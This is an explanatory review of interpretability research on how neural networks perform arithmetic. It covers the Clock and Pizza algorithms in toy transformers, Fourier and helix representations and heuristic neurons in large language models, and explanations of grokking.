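The weights are periodic. Of the 56 distinct frequencies for modulus 113, the embedding has sizeable components at only six, and later parts of the network use five of those. The map from the MLP neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55% of the map's size.

The activations also fit the algorithm. When Nanda and colleagues measured the MLP's output along those ten directions, sines and cosines of w(a + b) explained between 93 and 98% of the variance. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in the logits, more than 1.4 million scores across all inputs and candidate answers.

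A good fit could still describe a by-product of the real computation, so the team also removed parts of the computation, a procedure called ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. When the team removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The rest was therefore, on balance, noise that made the network slightly worse. In a similar test on the MLP's output, the loss halved when the team kept only the ten directions and rose to 5.27 when they kept everything else. Guessing at random gives a loss of about 4.7.

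Four more training runs from different random starting weights produced the same algorithm with different frequencies. One run used 40, 44 and 53, and another used 2, 9, 19 and 31. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also reports Fourier multiplication in a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one after another instead of through attention. In that paper, interventions on the weights show that the network's high accuracy depends on its Fourier frequencies.

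### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. In some of them, they fixed the attention to be the same for both numbers, so that these networks could not use attention to multiply. These networks still placed the numbers on circles and reached perfect accuracy, but the Clock formula described their logits poorly. Zhong and colleagues proposed a different procedure, which they called the Pizza algorithm because it works inside the circle.

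The network averages two points instead of adding two angles. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 12 and 1 lies at 15°, half the angle of the answer, 1 o'clock. The midpoint between 10 and 3 also lies at 15°, but much closer to the centre. The midpoint between 6 and 7 lies directly opposite, at 195°. All three pairs add up to 1 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, and the points closer to that line than to any other form two opposite pizza slices.

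In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The network now has to double the angle and treat opposite slices alike. Absolute values do both approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A ReLU layer can produce an absolute value easily, by adding one neuron that responds to positive inputs to another that responds to negative ones. The resulting score is

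|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart a and b are. The factor is zero when they are directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, the centre, so the network cannot use the midpoint to distinguish the two sums. To compute them correctly, it needs other frequencies, at which the numbers in each pair are not opposite.

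The Pizza formula predicts that a network using only one circle will fail at particular differences between a and b. Zhong and colleagues tested this by leaving a fixed-attention network with only one of its circles. Its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the failures came at the predicted differences. When they reduced an ordinary transformer in the same way, its accuracy did not depend on the difference. For the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits of each isolated circle, and the Clock formula about 75%.

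The team then varied attention strength continuously between the two designs and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock, which came at a higher attention strength in wider networks. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task, and between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers, met the team's strict test for circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future work to analyze. A search for circles alone could therefore miss the solutions that many small transformers learned.

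### Attempts at a single account

McCracken and colleagues see one abstract algorithm behind both the Clock and the Pizza, and they compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. In the network, each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates that lie close together on its circle, and the groups for different frequencies overlap at the right answer. Unlike the theorem, this approximate version also works for a prime modulus, which has no smaller factors to divide by.

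They assume that the input to each neuron in the first MLP layer is a wave in a plus a wave in b, roughly cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where the phases φ and ψ shift the two waves. They found that this held across many networks, including transformers of both supposed types. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues worked out that if the two phases are equal in every neuron, the neurons together receive only the sum of the two points on the circle, which is twice the Pizza midpoint. If the phases are independent, the neurons receive both positions separately, and the data form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case gives the Clock, in which the inputs to the MLP would already contain the angle of a + b.

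In the published network that Zhong and colleagues had classed as a Clock, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs at one frequency, and the points filled a disc, as in the Pizza. The neurons were also most active when a and b were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the torus in a network that had no attention and received the two embeddings side by side. They conclude that the Clock could work in theory but does not arise naturally.

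These results challenge the account of the middle step in particular. If the inputs to the MLP contain only sums of waves, the ReLU neurons must do the multiplying, whereas Nanda and colleagues attributed part of it to two attention heads. The evidence from the output doesn't show which account is right, because the Pizza also produces the sine and cosine of w(a + b), though less cleanly. Both the Clock and the Pizza start with numbers on circles at a few frequencies and end with scores that peak at the correct sum.

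### The same dispute over permutations

Researchers have disagreed even more sharply about how networks combine rearrangements of five objects, one of the tasks in the first grokking experiment. There are 120 rearrangements, and the result of combining two depends on which is applied first, so they do not behave like numbers on a circle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks solve this task with a general version of the Clock. Each rearrangement can be represented by a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to applying their rearrangements in turn. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by how close the product is to c's matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score becomes 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock's score up to a constant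 factor.

The evidence resembled that for modular addition. In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the theory's predictions for two types of matrix explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and the loss fell by 70% when they replaced the logits with this approximation. However, different training runs learned different types of matrix, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished two forms of universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar solutions. Their results supported the weak form, in which all networks draw on one family of circuits, but not the strong form, in which they all learn the same circuits. They wrote that if universality is false, researchers should focus on scalable methods that work directly on the models they care about.

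Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except to work out whether a rearrangement consists of an odd or even number of swaps. Instead, the neurons sorted rearrangements into cosets, which are sets such as "all those that put object 1 in position 5". The inputs to a typical neuron cancel when the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular coset, so an active neuron rules that coset out, and enough active neurons together rule out every answer but one.

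To test this, the team altered 128 trained networks in ways whose effects the theory predicted. Reversing the sign of both inputs to the neurons should preserve the cancellations, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing only one should destroy them, and accuracy fell to 0%. If the neurons detect whether their inputs cancel, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should also help, because ReLU outputs zero in half of the cases where they don't cancel. With this change, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. The matrix theory gave no reason to expect this improvement, and most of the evidence for that theory was also consistent with the coset explanation.

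Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how the neurons combine. Their explanation combines the two accounts by showing that the matrices permute a small set of learned vectors. They also set a stricter test, under which researchers who understand a network should be able to write a program that guarantees its accuracy without trying every input. For 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, programs based on the coset explanation could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%. Programs based on the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

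They also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset explanation could not be true, and the effects were in the same direction as before. Such interventions can refute an explanation, but passing them supports it less than it seems to. This is especially true for language models, which have too many possible inputs for researchers to test them all.

### What a search in a large model would have to find

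A large model need not use the same frequencies as the toy network, or rely as heavily on a few of them. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, compared a transformer with two plain MLPs on addition modulo 97. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the strength of the transformer's embedding but only about 75% in the MLPs. Manir and Rupa suggest that attention favours sparser solutions. The comparison can't establish that, because each network was trained only once, and the transformer had a different optimizer (the rule that turns slopes of the loss into weight changes) and much stronger weight decay. One of the transformer's five frequencies was also 0, a constant that carries no information about the number.

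Researchers also should not expect a large model to divide the work between heads and neurons in the same way. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) notes that many different circuits can implement one algorithm, so researchers have to look for the steps of the calculation, wherever in the model they take place.

Fourier features for the two numbers would be the easiest part of the method to detect in a large model, but finding them would not be enough to show that the model uses the method. The toy network's embedding contained a sixth frequency that later layers hardly used, and Zhong and colleagues found whole circles in one of their networks that contributed little to its answers. Researchers would also have to find activity that follows the sine and cosine of w(a + b) where the model computes the sum, and show that later layers use it to raise the score of the right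 answer.

The toy explanation also predicts the effects of interventions. Removing the relevant frequencies should damage addition much more than removing other directions of similar size. If a researcher rotates the represented sum by the angle for three steps at every frequency the model uses, the model's answer should increase by three. The researcher could tell a Clock from a Pizza by isolating one frequency and checking whether the model fails when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of that frequency's circle. A language model also has to add ordinary numbers, which do not return to zero after 112. A circle can supply only a remainder, such as the last digit of a sum, so even a perfect match to the toy circuit would not explain how the model computes the size of the answer.

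## Whether large language models add the same way

Several teams have found circles like the toy network's in large language models, although models that learn arithmetic from ordinary text have no obvious need for them. One team concluded that the models add with the Clock algorithm. Another studied some of the same models and found a large collection of partial rules rather than a single algorithm. Most of this work covers sums of two single-token numbers in open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

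### Rough size and exact remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2-XL in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024). The model has 48 layers, about 1.5 billion parameters and a separate token for every number up to 520. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with neither number above 260, until it answered 99.74% of held-out questions correctly. To follow the calculation, they converted the model's internal state after each layer directly into scores for the possible answers, skipping the remaining layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one.

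They applied the same conversion to each attention layer and each MLP separately. Some raise the scores of all numbers near the correct sum, which narrows down its size. Others raise the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the sum when divided by a number such as 2. For 15 + 93, for instance, the MLP in layer 33 raises the scores of all even numbers, because 108 is even.

These scores form waves across the range of possible answers. A wave's period is the distance from one peak to the next, so a wave of period 10 that peaks at 108 also peaks at 98 and 118. The strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Long waves, with periods of up to 520, change too gradually to separate 108 from 107, but they raise the scores of numbers of about the right size. The toy network also picks out one answer by adding waves of several frequencies. The long waves help determine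 how large the sum is, which modular addition does not require.

Zhou and colleagues then removed either the long waves or the short ones (with a period of about 10 or less) from the outputs of different components. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

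The model made the kinds of mistakes the explanation predicts. Without long waves in the MLPs, it was wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. These results are much better evidence than the presence of the waves alone, because they show that the model's answers depend on the waves.

The short waves came from pretraining. When the team trained the same architecture on addition alone, starting from random weights, it reached 94.44% accuracy, but it had no strong short waves and its answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95%. Its accuracy rose to 100% in all five runs when the team gave it fixed number embeddings from a pretrained model. But in the toy network, the circles came from training on the sums.

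The team found similar waves in GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models that it had not trained further. It could study only the mistakes of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, because outsiders have no access to their internals. All of the GPT models' wrong answers and 87% of PaLM-2's were off by a multiple of 10. That fits a calculation that gets the remainder after division by 10 right but the size of the sum wrong. But a person who adds column by column and makes a mistake in the tens column is also off by a multiple of 10, so the error pattern is weak evidence for waves.

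### The helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed that language models add using the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found in a one-layer toy transformer. Tegmark had co-written the paper that named this procedure the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have between 6 and 8 billion parameters, on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them correctly, respectively.

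In all three, the internal state for a number a was close to

helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)),

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry grows steadily with a, and the other eight place a on four circles. A line combined with one circle traces a helix, hence the name. C is a matrix that converts these nine values into the model's much longer vectors, and Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated it by regression. The periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out in the data. They included 100 partly because it was also strong and partly because people count in base 10, so the formula has some of their expectations built in.

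To test whether the model uses the helix, they used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on a sum such as a + b, then ran it again with a different first number. In the second run, they replaced the state for that number with the fitted helix for a. If the helix contains the information the model uses to add, the score of the answer to a + b should rise. They compared this rise with the effect of copying the whole state and with a baseline from principal component analysis (PCA), which has as many dimensions as the helix but uses the directions in which the states vary most.

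| Task | Whole state | Helix | PCA baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix recovered most of the effect of the whole state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order did not, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result. But the helix did worse than the baseline on division, multiplication and the equation. The equation result is the most surprising, because the answer is just a. For some tasks, the model evidently uses information about a number that the helix leaves out.

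Kantamneni and Tegmark divide addition in GPT-J, which has 28 layers, into four steps.

1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, with some help from attention.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, along with a few heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

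Addition depends mostly on a small part of the model. Twenty of the 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' total effect, and eleven of the 28 MLPs account for 95% of the MLPs' total effect. With 1% of the neurons active and the rest held at their average values, the model answers 80% of the prompts correctly. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to those neurons with fitted waves in a, b and a + b, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

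The evidence is weakest for the third step. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine two helices into one, and only suspect that the angle-addition identities are involved. As in the toy network, finding the sine and cosine of the sum does not show whether the model used the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. The results support circles at the start and end of the calculation, but calling it the Clock also makes a claim about the steps in between. Kantamneni and Tegmark also note that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, and that the Clock may be one of several methods working together.

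### When a peak in the spectrum means little

Researchers usually look for circles by calculating a Fourier spectrum, which shows how strongly the embeddings of successive numbers vary at each period. A peak at period 10 suggests that the model treats 8, 18 and 28 as related, but Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Convergent Evolution* that such peaks are too common to be evidence of this. Peaks at 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every language model they examined and in older word embeddings, which are not language models. They even appeared in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. Four of the five researchers had also written the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL, so the group was revising its own interpretation.

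A stricter test is whether a simple linear classifier can work out a number's remainder from its embedding. Researchers trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text and scored the classifiers from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). Classifiers using the transformer's embeddings scored 96 for remainders after division by 2 and 85 for division by 10. Those using embeddings from an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, stayed at chance for both, although the LSTM's peak at period 10 was higher than the transformer's.

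Fu and colleagues proved that this can happen, and a small example shows why. Each number from 0 to 99 sits on a line at its last digit plus B times its tens digit. If B is 0.05, the numbers ending in 3 lie between 3 and 3.45 and those ending in 4 lie between 4 and 4.45, so a classifier can easily separate them. If B is 5, the number 13 lands at 3 + 5 = 8, the same position as the number 8, so no classifier can tell the two apart by position. The peak is still equally high in both cases, because it depends only on how far apart the average positions of the ten last-digit groups are, and changing B moves all ten averages by the same amount.

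A peak shows that groups of numbers with different remainders have different averages. Without a peak, the averages coincide and no linear classifier can identify the remainder better than chance. But even a very high peak doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier can identify the remainder, because it doesn't show how widely each group is spread around its average.

The training text determines whether the groups are distinct as well as present. When the team replaced every number in the text with one drawn at random according to how often each number appeared overall, the peaks remained but the classifier did no better than chance. When they swapped whole sequences of numbers between passages, the transformer's score for division by 10 fell from 85 to 29. Apparently the model learns usable remainders largely from which numbers appear with which words and which numbers appear together.

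This result weakens any claim that rests on a spectrum alone, including the 2024 comparison of embeddings across pretrained models. It weakens the experiments on GPT-2-XL and GPT-J much less, because researchers there removed or replaced the waves and the answers changed. Large models also pass the stricter test, since Fu and colleagues report almost perfect classifiers for division by 2, 5 and 10 in models of 124 million to 671 billion parameters. This extends the evidence to models much larger than those in which researchers have traced addition, but only for how models represent numbers, not how they add them.

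Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, likewise found close agreement between models. The embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families had the same 63 strongest frequencies. Given what Fu and colleagues found, the models could have learned those frequencies from the text alone. Štefánik and colleagues' stronger evidence is that they could recover the actual numbers from the models' internal states. Decoders built from sine waves usually did so with over 90% accuracy in six models, as the models processed ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. A decoder fitted to one middle layer mostly worked on the others. Štefánik and colleagues also reduced arithmetic errors by making the representations more precisely wave-like, which again suggests the models use them.

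#### Why the periods divide 10

Fu and colleagues also trained 300-million-parameter transformers only on addition. In one set-up, the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from carries, because anything above 999 passes to the next token. These networks developed clear groups for division by 2, 5 and 10. In the other set-up, every number and every sum fitted into one token, so nothing wrapped around. The representations in these networks varied with the optimizer and the random starting weights. One run generalized late, as in grokking, and another with the same optimizer never generalized.

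When Fu and colleagues changed the number base, the periods changed too. Training in base 15 produced groups for periods 3, 5 and 15, but training in base 16 produced none. They attribute this to 16, unlike 10 or 15, not being a product of two smaller numbers with no common factor.

These experiments connect the toy network with the language models by showing that circles arise reliably when the task contains remainders. The remainders come from the modulus in the toy task and from the digits in decimal arithmetic, which is why decimal arithmetic favours periods of 2, 5 and 10. This dependence on remainders also explains why GPT-2-XL developed no short-period waves when it learned single-token addition from scratch.

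### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) started from individual neurons and reached a different description. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. By patching one component at a time, they found a circuit that reproduces 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the right answer, when everything outside the circuit is held at its average. In Llama3-8B, the answer forms in the MLPs of the last 16 layers, and about 200 neurons in each of those layers are enough for each operation.

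Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons for all pairs of numbers and saw simple patterns. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond to an even first number, or to results with a particular remainder. The subtraction 226 − 68 = 158 activates several of these neurons at once. Each raises the score of 158 a little, and together they put it ahead of the other answers. The researchers call this collection of simple rules a "bag of heuristics".

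The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if there was more than 60% overlap between the prompts that most activated it and the prompts the rule covers. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% followed at least one rule. Because a 60% overlap is fairly lenient and the researchers drew up the list of rules after looking at the patterns, they also tested whether the rules matter. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the prompts it covers fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other prompts. Several rules support each answer, so accuracy did not collapse.

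The bag of heuristics could also explain the model's mistakes. Prompts the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, although the team had expected fewer. But together those neurons supported the right answer slightly less, either because some failed to respond when they should have or because they raised its score too little. The comparison used only 50 prompts of each kind, so it is suggestive at best.

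The rules developed gradually in Pythia-6.9B. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of the model from step 23,000, the earliest that did arithmetic well, to the end of training at step 143,000. They saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, the way the general procedure replaces memorization in the toy network. Fu and colleagues also saw the peaks and the usable remainders grow smoothly in their own transformer.

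#### Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that breaks the computation into features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and followed how the features influence one another. They found two main paths. One uses the approximate sizes of the two numbers to estimate the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, and contains a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to answers ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95.

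Because the substitute is an imperfect copy, the researchers checked the explanation by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. When they suppressed the corresponding feature for 9, it answered 91, although by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. These interventions confirmed that the last digit has its own path, but they did not confirm every detail of that path.

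A model needs an intermediate step such as "6 plus 9" because of how neurons work. Suppose a neuron receives one input that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second, and is active when their total is positive. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because these two problems together use the same four inputs as the first two. So no such neuron can detect a sum of 5 and nothing else, and the model first has to combine several less exact detectors.

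### Whether the two accounts conflict

For addition, the helix and the heuristics largely describe the same thing at different levels. The helix describes how the model represents numbers, and the heuristics describe what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that responds whenever the sum is a multiple of 5 follows a rule, and its activity also forms a wave of period 5. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 follows a rule about size, and a few long waves can approximate its activity. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the same sort of neurons that Nikankin and colleagues sorted by rule, and both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

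The accounts disagree about how uniform the method is. All three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark tested did worse on larger numbers, whereas a perfect Clock would add every pair of numbers equally well. The drop makes more sense if the answer depends on many rules of uneven quality. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation are unique to that operation, and the helix explains multiplication and division less well than addition. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some influential features respond to sums that begin with particular digits, a pattern that the four periods of the helix do not capture. These findings support Nikankin and colleagues' view that the Fourier account is partial.

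In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on a task where the circuit found in toy networks seemed especially likely to reappear. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. This is addition modulo 12, and earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle. The model could have answered by rotating six steps around that circle, as a toy network would.

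The model instead treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and in later layers converts 14 to February. The team showed this by copying the relevant part of the internal state between prompts. When they copied it from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from the month question into a sum, the model tended to answer 14. The state at that point also distinguishes 9 from 21, even though both correspond to September. For month questions that the model answers wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", the copied state still gave the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases, so the model can add the numbers and then fail to convert the result.

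The addition itself looks more like the toy circuit. Most of it happens in the MLP of layer 18, where Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, that take part in sums involving months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons fall into groups that each compute the sum for one period, such as 2, 5 or 10, much as the toy network's neurons divide the work by frequency. Each neuron both follows a simple rule about remainders and forms part of a Fourier representation.

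Feucht and colleagues also changed the represented sum directly, which is the kind of intervention needed to test the toy explanation. They changed the position on each circle to match a different total and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. For "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. Across all four tasks, the answers generally moved to the intended target, but only when the team made the waves ten times as strong as usual. The team takes this as a sign that the circles alone may not fully control the later layers. All of these results come from one model.

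Feucht and colleagues also found that when they copied a state from a question about months into a sum, the model sometimes favoured 114 as well as 14. The two numbers have the same position on every circle whose period divides 100. They suggest that the model never needs to represent hundreds when it counts months, so the copied state does not determine whether the answer is 14 or 114.

### Longer numbers and carrying

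Single-token sums avoid most of the difficulty of carrying. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that language models represent and process numbers digit by digit. *Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication errors, reports that this earlier research found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that store a three-digit number as one token. This fits the circles reasonably well, since a number's position on a circle of period 10 gives its last digit. But each digit of a longer sum also depends on what the columns to its right carry over.

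Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied addition in Qwen3-4B, an open model of about 4 billion parameters, using 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to estimate the carry into each column before it has written the digits to the right. Wen and colleagues propose that it uses a continuous quantity for this instead of a whole number. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. The quantity for the hundreds column is therefore 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, and rounding down gives the correct carry of 1.

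A small error in the model's estimate would not change the digit if the value were 1.51, but it could easily push 1.98 past 2 and make the digit one too large. As this predicts, Wen and colleagues found that errors clustered near whole numbers. They also found that the final layer's states for a value of 0.9 lay closer to those for the next carry than the states for 0.1 did. Classifiers could often recover the correct digit from the internal state even when the model wrote the wrong one, and a check based on these signals corrected some mistakes.

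Addition modulo 113 in a single token has no carries, so studying the toy circuit could not have led anyone to this mechanism. The complete explanation of the toy network therefore left out a large part of ordinary addition.

### Which parts of the toy circuit have a counterpart

Like the toy network, language models of up to about 8 billion parameters use circles at the beginning and end of the calculation. Several teams have altered or removed these circles and changed the answers in the predicted way. Groups of neurons with different periods also divide the work, at least in Llama-3.1-8B. The periods differ from the toy network's because decimal notation favours factors of 10, whereas the toy network could use almost any frequency. Language models also track the approximate size of the sum, and they rely on many overlapping rules, some of them unreliable, rather than the toy network's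 one compact procedure.

No one has proven that any language model multiplies sines and cosines as the Clock requires. Isolating one frequency would distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, but this test is harder in a large model than in a one-layer network because other layers and overlapping rules can hide the Pizza's characteristic failures. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

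The evidence also does not cover the strongest current systems. The heuristics account extends to Llama3-70B, and the result for a 671-billion-parameter model concerns only embeddings. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial model, but it is far from the frontier of late 2026. Kantamneni and Tegmark expect that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms. They also expect that models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, need further steps to combine the digits.

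## Why small networks grok

A network that groks memorizes the answers to its training examples quickly and, more slowly, learns a general rule that also gets them right. Once it fits the training examples, some pressure must still favour the rule, or the network will keep failing on new examples. In most toy experiments, that pressure is weight decay. The main explanations share this outline but differ on why the rule comes late and what replaces weight decay in runs without it.

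### Progress before the jump

Nanda and colleagues wanted to know whether their network was making progress while its test accuracy was still low. They knew which five frequencies the finished network used to add modulo 113, so they could measure how much the network relied on them at each point in training. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in performance and are causally linked to it.

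The restricted loss is calculated from scores that keep only the waves in a + b at the five frequencies, plus a constant. If it is low, the general circuit could solve the task by itself. The excluded loss is calculated on the training examples, from scores with those five frequencies removed. Memorized answers should be spread across all frequencies, so a network that has only memorized should do almost as well without these five, while one that relies on the circuit should do much worse.

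The two measures divide the run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the training and test losses hardly change. But the excluded loss rises, which means the network increasingly depends on the circuit, even for examples it had already memorized. The sum of its squared weights falls over the same period, which suggests that weight decay drives the change. In the cleanup phase, the weights shrink faster as the network loses its memorized answers. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumps only in this phase, after it has built the circuit.

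The circuit can grow for thousands of epochs without improving accuracy because only the highest-scoring answer counts. On an unseen pair, the circuit raises the score of the right answer, while leftover memorization raises the score of a wrong one. The network is wrong when the circuit adds 5 and memorization adds 6, and right once those numbers are reversed. A small, gradual change in their relative strength can therefore correct the network's answers on many pairs at about the same time.

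In the team's four other runs, the network also finished memorizing at around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. The team could not have used the progress measures to predict those times, because it calculated the measures from frequencies it identified only after training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of mechanistic interpretability, still describes progress measures as tools that researchers typically derive from a finished mechanism and then apply to earlier stages of training. To use them on a language model, researchers would first have to explain the relevant circuit in that model.

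### Why weight decay favours the rule

Vikrant Varma, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that the general circuit wins because it needs smaller weights. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by making its scores larger, which makes its answers more confident. Larger scores normally require larger weights, and weight decay penalizes those. The total that training reduces is

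prediction loss + (α/2) × P²,

where α is the strength of weight decay and P² is the sum of the squared weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, training can still reduce the total by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A circuit that adds correctly can handle another pair of numbers without any change, but memorizing another pair takes extra weight. Suppose that, for scores of a certain size, the general circuit needs a P² of 100 regardless of the number of examples, while memorization needs 0.05 per example. Memorization is then more efficient with 1,000 examples, where it needs 50, but less efficient with 4,000, where it needs 200. The two are equally efficient at 2,000 examples, the critical dataset size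 in this invented case. Changing α does not move this point, because α multiplies both P² values equally.

The general circuit's efficiency explains why the network ends up using it, but not why this happens late, so Varma and colleagues also assume that the network learns this circuit more slowly. They tested whether these assumptions are enough to produce grokking in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables. The general table gave the right answer for every input. The other gave the right answer for training inputs and a confident wrong answer for test inputs. Training adjusted only the strength of each table. When the general table was both more efficient and slower to gain strength, the simulation produced grokking. When it was less efficient, the test loss stayed high. When both tables gained strength at the same speed, the test loss fell together with the training loss. The simulation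 shows that these conditions can produce grokking, but not that they hold in real networks.

#### Making a network lose the rule

The team therefore tested predictions about real one-layer transformers, mostly on addition modulo 113. To measure how large the weights must be for memorization alone, it trained networks on random answers, which follow no rule. To measure this for the general circuit, it used large training sets and checked that waves accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. As predicted, memorizing more examples took larger weights to produce logits of the same size, while the general circuit needed weights of the same size whatever the size of the training set. The size needed also varied considerably between networks with different random starting weights.

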